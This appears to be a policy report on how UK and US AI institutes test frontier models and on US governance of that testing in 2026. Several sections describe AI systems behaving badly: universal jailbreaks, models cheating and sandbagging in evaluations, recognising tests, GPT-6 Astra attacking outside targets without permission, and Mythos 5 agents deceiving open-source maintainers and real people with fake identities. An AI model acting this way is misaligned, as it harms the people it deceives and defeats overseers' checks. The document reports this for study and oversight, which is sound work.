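In biology and chemistry, the institute compared models with experts who had PhDs or similar professional experience. It asked more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the experts in biology in 2024, and by 2025 the best biology score was about 60% higher than theirs.

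A model that answers questions well may not be much help in a laboratory, so AISI also tested practical assistance. It asked people without specialist training to write protocols (step-by-step experimental instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who used only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The comparison with internet users measures what AI adds to information that people can already find.

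The institute also reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, but it published few details of that work. The models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they struggled to design one from start to finish.

To study loss of control, the institute tested some of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission, such as buying computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts across 11 tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded in more than 60%. The tasks were simplified versions of the real activities, and the models did worse at the later steps, such as installing a copy and keeping it running. The institute found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

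### Safeguards

The institute found a universal jailbreak for each system it tested for the Trends Report. A universal jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. The answers the institute obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Some systems had nevertheless become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons and other biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's.

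DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented this to the public as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That description is too broad, because the comparison covered only two models in one of the best-defended areas. The institute stressed that progress was uneven. Some recent models remained easy to break, and safeguards were usually weaker outside biology.

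More capable models were not reliably safer, either. The institute found almost no relationship between models' scores on a difficult science test and their resistance to attack, with scores accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. It concluded that safeguards depend mainly on how much effort a company puts into them.

### Persuasion

UK AISI's study of persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, had more than 76,000 participants. The researchers measured participants' attitudes on political issues before and after conversations with AI models. They used models of different sizes and trained some of them to persuade, which let them separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

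Larger models were more persuasive, but training models specifically for persuasion made a bigger difference. A small open model trained this way could rival a much larger commercial one. This matters for oversight because a group without the money to build a frontier model might still be able to train a persuasive small one.

The instruction that made the models most persuasive was to fill the conversation with facts that sounded checkable, but it also made them less accurate.

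The study measured attitude changes after conversations the researchers had arranged, so it does not show how much chatbots influence elections. AISI's other findings about ordinary use are less worrying. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a separate experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the internet, and both groups became less likely to believe false claims. The results are compatible because answering a voter's questions is different from following instructions to change the voter's mind.

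### Unauthorised attacks in simulations

The tests of hacking ability measure what a model can do when told to attack. In September 2026 the institute published a test of what GPT-6 Astra would attack without permission. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the institute gave the model a security exercise inside a simulation and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It then recorded whether the model attacked targets outside the exercise with a supply chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on.

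GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The institute then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

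GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The ambiguous reply may have contributed to some of the attacks, but it does not account for all of them, because telling the model to use its judgement did not remove the limits already set in its instructions.

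The institute's main caution was that the model might have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute concluded that similar behaviour was possible outside a simulation. It noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. The 29.2% figure is a rate for one kind of situation with the safeguards off, not an estimate of how often the public version would attack anyone.

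OpenAI reached a different overall judgement. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because a model may break fewer rules across a wide range of tests and still break more in a particular type of hacking exercise. The British result supports a caution, added on 9 September to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of failures in the company's tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

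### Effects on developers

The clearest documented effect of government testing is that developers fix particular weaknesses. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case from July 2025 involving ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI presented the case as an example of collaboration that improved security, and said it had worked quickly to resolve the flaws that testers found.

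UK AISI has had a similar effect on safeguards against biological misuse. Beaumont wrote that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities and led to concrete measures against them. These accounts come from the developers and testers, who have reasons to present their cooperation as a success, but they are still better evidence of influence than a general promise to take findings seriously. OpenAI's account is especially useful because it identifies the product and the flaws.

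Some of the fixes come only after the public has access. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in DSIT's announcement that the government worked with developers to find weaknesses and fix them "before they are widely used". CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but did its attack testing on the released product.

There is less evidence that government findings lead developers to limit who can use a model. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities after deciding that the model had reached the "Critical" level in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes that decision to the company's own investigation, in which the model found ways to break out of a web browser's protections and take control of a well-defended operating system. Anthropic likewise limited access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model. UK AISI had tested the model before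 release, but did not claim in its published evaluation to have played any part in Anthropic's decision.

The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter safeguards than the version that solved Zero Energy, and OpenAI requires an additional security review for wider access. OpenAI has not said that the British results prompted either measure.

No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of a finding by UK AISI or the US centre. Findings could still have had an influence in private, because a company can postpone a launch without explaining why. But the release of GPT-6 Astra shows that a troubling result does not necessarily prevent a launch. UK AISI tested the model before its release, but OpenAI had been offering it to customers for more than three weeks when the institute published its findings on unauthorised attacks.

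## How far can the test results be relied on?

Test results can understate a model's abilities if the testers stop too early or the model holds back, and overstate them if the model cheats. Even an accurate score comes from an artificial setting. A more serious problem arose in July 2026, when the agents in one test acted against real people.

### Computing budget

Testers usually limit how many tokens an AI agent may use on a task. A low limit saves money but cuts off attempts that would have succeeded. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, varied the limit on tests of hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare.

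On the institute's short hacking tasks, models kept solving more tasks as the token limit rose. About 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some of those took up to 50 million. On two public software benchmarks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On the healthcare benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

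An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A low fixed token limit therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's time horizon.

| Measure of hacking ability | Limit of 2.5 million tokens | Limit of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of one recent model (80% success) | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
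| Time horizon at the frontier (80% success) | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| Doubling time, for models released over the past year | 67–91 days | 40–50 days |

The doubling times come from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, which covered a longer period, also used the lower limit, so it partly reflected how the institute ran its tests. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain because the institute has few tasks of that length.

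AISI kept the token limit low on purpose. Without it, the latest models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate their time horizons. A common limit also makes it possible to compare models, but the comparison is not quite fair to newer ones. AISI and the AI security company Irregular had already found in March 2026 that newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low limit hides more of their ability than of older models' ability.

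The UK institute now tests models at several computing budgets to find the point where more computing stops helping. It warned in a briefing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (summarised in MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026), so it is also trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones.

The Zero Energy results showed that even long runs are still fairly cheap. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run there used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 2.5 million would have stopped it after about 3% of that total. Time may be the bigger constraint, since GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, which is a lot for testers who have a model for only a few days before its release.

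### Cheating

AISI counts it as cheating when a model reaches its goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model AISI checked for cheating had attempted it. CyberScoop names the five models as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

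AISI used another AI model to search the records of its hacking tests for cheating. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not part of the exercise, or probed the testing software for the answer. The more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI took this to suggest that cheating depends on how a company trains its model as well as on the model's ability.

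Asking a model whether it cheated does not work well. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI could not check the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in this way, because it did not have full access to it.

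AISI guards against cheating mainly by having people read the transcripts before it publishes a score. To the best of its knowledge, none of its published results include successful cheating. That is decent assurance for now, but reading transcripts takes time, and the institute worries that faster releases will leave evaluators too little time to do it.

The US centre found the same problem in its own records. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI described models that looked up published answers to hacking challenges and models that disabled the checks meant to test their code. On one internal test, models were supposed to exploit a known software flaw, but in 4.8% of runs they got credit by crashing the server instead. On the two public benchmarks the centre examined, each type of cheating produced a successful answer in at most 0.3% of runs.

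These rates are much lower than AISI's figure for GPT-5.4, but CAISI counted only cheating that worked, while AISI counted attempts. The two bodies also define cheating differently. Under CAISI's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, even if it breaks no stated rule. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing such gaps, writing clear rules into the instructions and using AI tools to help people review transcripts.

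METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much cheating can affect a result. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting cheating as failure may make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. METR did not consider the figures robust.

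### Recognising a test and underperforming on purpose

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. This is mainly a problem for tests of behaviour, because the model may follow the rules only when it notices a test. A dangerous model could also get a low score on tests of ability by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging.

Testers can see evaluation awareness when a model writes about it, but preventing it is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Although the institute had taken steps to hide where the agent was, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

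Sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability, is harder to detect. AISI has compared ten detection methods in an auditing game, where one team prepares models that underperform and another team tries to find them. The researchers can check the results of the game because they know which models underperform. They don't know this in a real test, where a model that hides an ability can get the same score as one that lacks it.

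Looking for tasks on which a new model does worse than its predecessor would be only a rough check for sandbagging. In AISI's work on computing budgets, newer models did worse on roughly 10–30% of tasks, so this check would produce many false alarms. Searching models' written reasoning cannot rule out sandbagging or cheating.

### Simulated and real targets

Zero Energy differs from real company networks in many ways. It has no cloud services, no real users, and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that companies tend to accumulate. AISI itself noted that a network without cloud services is unusual today. The models also had one narrow goal, to gain administrative control of one part of the network.

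Old systems and careless staff can make a real network easier to enter than the range, while a security team that can detect intruders and shut them out can make it harder to attack. A success rate on the range therefore cannot be converted into a success rate against real companies. Help Net Security notes that the institute also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### The July 2026 incident

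Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in a UK AISI test took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, in 122 runs with seven models. The agents worked on virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems. They had access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

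The institute later identified 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These counts are a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts the first agent had left behind.

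In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code.

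The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, although some of the agents' actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were careful.

The institute discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Agents had been acting outside the limits of the test since 25 July. AISI warned GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left before disclosing the incident, on 4 August according to Forkast.

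The institute had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a sandbox. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the mistake was not the only cause. The instructions did not specifically forbid deceiving people, because the institute had thought the models' training made such a rule unnecessary.

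AISI had some warning. Four days before the incident began, it published an article on cheating that described another hacking test, which had accidentally been made impossible to solve. In that test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. AISI then strengthened those systems but left internet access open in its cyber ranges. It later admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved.

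Other testers made different mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests built by one of its evaluation partners. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

### Did the model know its targets were real?

AISI's first technical report, which Willison quotes, left open whether the model was confused or knew what it was doing. The answer affects the remedy. If the model was confused, clearer information might have stopped it. If it knew what it was doing, this was an alignment failure. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

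In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would cause harm. The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people.

The researchers also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, but it never wrongly argued that they were real. The institute calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues found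 similar problems in other companies' models, though less often.

Anthropic ran its own analysis. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. All the replays started from one point in the original run, so the figures don't measure how often a model would reach that point on its own.

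AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. If they did recognise it, their good behaviour is much less reassuring.

A limitation of AISI's experiments is that the targets really were simulated, so Mythos 5's conclusion that nobody was real was correct, even if its reasons were bad. Still, the evidence it was given made little difference to what it did. This supports the advice of Järviniemi and colleagues to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that it believes the situation is simulated. The advice also strengthens the case for taking GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks seriously.

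### Making tests safer

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months, during which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. The institute had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them. It had said in August that designers should assume a capable model may try to exceed its limits.

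On 16 October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA responded with general guidance, a list of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced models. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise giving agents only the access they need, preparing ways to shut them down, and restarting work only when senior leaders accept the risk. They also ask organisations to report incidents and near-misses to CAISSI voluntarily.

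Safer tests can be less realistic. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, although a real attacker could look up information and download tools. Some abilities may go unmeasured because testing them would put outsiders at risk.

### What a test can establish

If a model completes a task and the testers have ruled out cheating, they have shown that it can do that task under those conditions. A failure is much harder to interpret. In November 2024, AISI published a template for an "inability" argument, which tries to show that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous hacking skills. The argument works only if the testers have found the limit of what the model can do. Results since April 2026 have largely ruled it out for the strongest models, so any case for their safety now has to rest on their safeguards and on how they behave.

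Tests of behaviour run into a statistical problem. Suppose a model never does anything harmful in *n* independent runs. The highest underlying rate of harmful behaviour, *p*, that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model takes no harmful actions in 100 test runs, its true rate of harmful actions could still be about 3%, which would mean about 30,000 harmful actions over a million similar tasks. Even this estimate assumes that the test resembles ordinary use and that the model behaves the same way in both. A government can reasonably issue a warning based on a few successful attacks, as the NCSC did in December, but it would need far more evidence than a test with no harmful actions to call a model safe.

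## What can the US centre do, and who directs it?

The US centre tests models and writes voluntary guidelines, but it has no power to stop a release. In June 2026 President Trump put other agencies in charge of the government's main scheme for testing new frontier models. White House officials also took a larger part in running the centre that year.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, therefore sets out what agencies must set up but places no duties on developers. Section 2 is about defending computer networks. Among other things, it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. Section 3 is about new models.

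Three agencies lead the work under section 3: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the Defense Department; and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The order gave them 60 days to produce a test and a framework for getting access to models.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's ability to hack. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Because the definition depends only on hacking ability, it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, although the centre's mandate covers biological and chemical risks.

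The director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. This could mean either setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has passed it. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the NSA as the gatekeeper, and considers it significant that the order gives this role to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them, and the public cannot comment on them as it usually can on federal standards. Secrecy helps testing, since developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is in the right place.

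The framework lets developers ask the government whether a model they are still developing is a covered frontier model. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not define a trusted partner or settle whether a foreign institute such as UK AISI could be one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example.

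A developer that followed the scheme would show its model to the government up to 30 days before releasing it to partners, which may be long before the public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a few days and still meet its terms.

The order does not mention CAISI, as the centre was then called. The three lead agencies must consult several officials when they design the benchmark and the framework, including the Commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The NSA director consults fewer officials about the determination, and Commerce is not among them.

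This partly follows the centre's existing mandate to lead "unclassified evaluations", but under the order the NSA leads and the Commerce Department advises. Under the earlier arrangement, Commerce hosted the centre's TRAINS Taskforce, which brought in experts from the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

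Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory system of "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models, so a developer that refuses to take part breaks no rule. Ropes & Gray still expects some pressure to join, because a voluntary scheme that most large companies use tends to become the standard for judging the rest.

The disclaimer also applies only to section 3 and does not limit the government's other powers. In the same month, the administration used export restrictions to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service suggests comparing the voluntary scheme with such direct intervention.

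The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that the order came with no new money. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the administration had already cut a third of the staff at CISA, one of the three lead agencies, and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

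### The unpublished framework

The agencies' deadline was 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the measures the tests would use or when companies would start using the framework. Wang (2026) reported this the next day in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

The benchmark might reveal what the NSA knows about hacking, which is a reasonable argument for keeping it secret. That argument is much weaker for the rest of the framework, because publishing how long the government has for a test, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result would give attackers little help. Unless those terms are published, it's hard to say whether the scheme gives the government more than the centre's agreements with five developers already did.

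It is also hard to say how much of the testing the centre does. Formally, its parent department only gives advice. But Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, reported in July that the White House had made the centre's work one of its main ways of deciding which models are a step change in hacking or other abilities. In October, CNA also described the centre as having a role in the framework. The centre may therefore do much of the technical work for decisions that other agencies make.

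### Changes of director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but removed him within days. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked someone else while Burns was still being hired.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, gave a different account in a letter to the Commerce secretary. Khanna (2026) wrote that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job, and that many people attributed this to its hostility towards Anthropic. The Commerce Department has not publicly confirmed that motive.

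Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, replaced Burns in April and resigned in July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced him out too. If the official was right, the department had not settled who would lead the centre in the longer term when it appointed him.

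Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. He had been director of NIST for less than three weeks and kept that job. The department said it expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". More than three months later it had not done so, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación from 8 November.

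The centre kept working during this period and published some of its most detailed reports in the week before Fall's departure and the week after. But a temporary head is in a weak position to argue with other agencies over who tests a model or who may see the results, and the government was deciding both questions in the summer of 2026.

### Reporting to the White House

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. According to CNA's summary, the officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

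The White House's involvement seems to have begun earlier. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months before. That would have been around April, when the department replaced Burns with Fall, and before Trump signed the executive order.

Responsibility for AI was also shifting within the White House. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two technology investors, had shaped the administration's policy, but by June Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described their influence as passing to a wider group of officials, with Lutnick among those now in charge. Several people therefore have some authority over the centre or the testing scheme around it.

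| Person or office | Role |
|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick, Commerce secretary | Heads the department to which the centre belongs |
| Arvind Raman, director of NIST | Acting director of the centre since July 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, White House | Would supervise three of the centre's senior officials under the plan reported in October |
| Director of the NSA | Makes the determination on covered frontier models |
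| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Leads the Super Intelligence Force and coordinates federal work on AI |

### Did the centre stop publishing?

The centre published two assessments of Chinese models in July, after the executive order. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

The claim comes from a June Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. In a June letter on the website of the Office of Senator Budd (2026), members of Congress cited the Journal's report and argued that open findings help other researchers. They also praised the centre for comparing Chinese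 and American models in public.

The centre had published such a comparison that spring. The centre found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested but about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

On 17 July the centre published its findings on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. These gaps are close to UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months.

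The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 helped write attack software, and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. It appeared to resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models the centre had tested. However, CAISI (2026) notes that users who run the model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

On 23 July, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published the second assessment, a joint test of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It appeared a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot planned to make the weights public, which gave defenders a little warning.

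One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

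On UK AISI's range "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts (95% Wilson interval: about 2% to 40%). Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The two institutes called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests they could run.

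The two reports are hard to reconcile with a complete ban on publishing. Officials may have imposed a short pause or one with exceptions, or blocked only some reports. The Associated Press may also be right about the months after the summer. The centre last updated the Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August, and in late November NIST's page for the centre still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment from July as news. That page is weak evidence, though, because it featured the July assessment even after the newer Kimi K3 report came out. The centre also joined the NSA and CISA in publishing guidance on AI incidents in October. Such guidance is useful, but it doesn't give the public the centre's findings about particular models.

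Khanna's main complaint was that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing information on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had told the centre to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". The key findings on GLM-5.2 do not cover it, and the Kimi K3 assessment is only about hacking. The phrase "as appropriate" allows the centre to leave the results out, but the omission is still odd because the administration had asked for this work. Khanna also asked why the centre had removed documents about its agreements with developers, and whether officials had blocked its reports. He requested answers by 1 September.

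Some delays began well before the executive order. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that he had seen the centre test the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, only for the results to "languish internally". He described American government testing of Chinese models as "slow and sporadic".

A more important gap concerns unreleased American models. Other researchers can repeat the centre's tests on GLM-5.2, but few can supply the missing information if the centre does not report on an unreleased model.

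### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new group to work out how the federal government should respond to advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the group has no statutory authority, so it can recommend rules but cannot impose them on a developer.

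Its charter gives it 120 days to develop recommendations. If that period began with the announcement, it will end on 1 February 2027. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and a review of how AI companies report hacks and other breaches among the subjects. Biosecurity makes this remit wider than the test for covered frontier models. Trump said the group would consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

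TechRadar argued that because models change so quickly, a short deadline could make the group more useful than a commission that spends years on a report. But a short deadline leaves open who will carry out the recommendations. The charter allows the administration to extend the work or transfer it to another body. The centre would be one obvious place for the technical part, but the administration has not announced such a plan.

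Other parts of the government have begun to organise around the group. The Justice Department set up its own task force in October and announced it on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Its work builds on section 4 of Executive Order 14409, which told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for hacking. Trump has also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks.

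The latest public step was a meeting on 3 December between members of the administration's AI task force and six companies that had signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September on internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, just before the 120 days would run out. The group could look at those commitments before it finishes, but one month of auditing would give it little evidence of how well they work.

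### More influence or less independence?

A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. The executive order gives this argument some support, because it requires the NSA director to consult the National Cyber Director, but not Commerce, about covered frontier models. Reporting to Cairncross would give the centre's experts a route into those decisions that the order does not give them through Commerce. Some people also told the Associated Press that the move could make the centre more prominent and perhaps raise its funding above the present $10 million a year.

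The UK's experience suggests that being close to the centre of government can help an institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued in July that UK AISI had more influence across its government than CAISI had in Washington. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI had, however, found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent a year earlier. The documents are an imperfect record because companies decide what goes in them, but they are among the few public signs of how much each institute contributes.

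Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was that such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center thinks that putting Clayton and Michael in charge of the Super Intelligence Force presents model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

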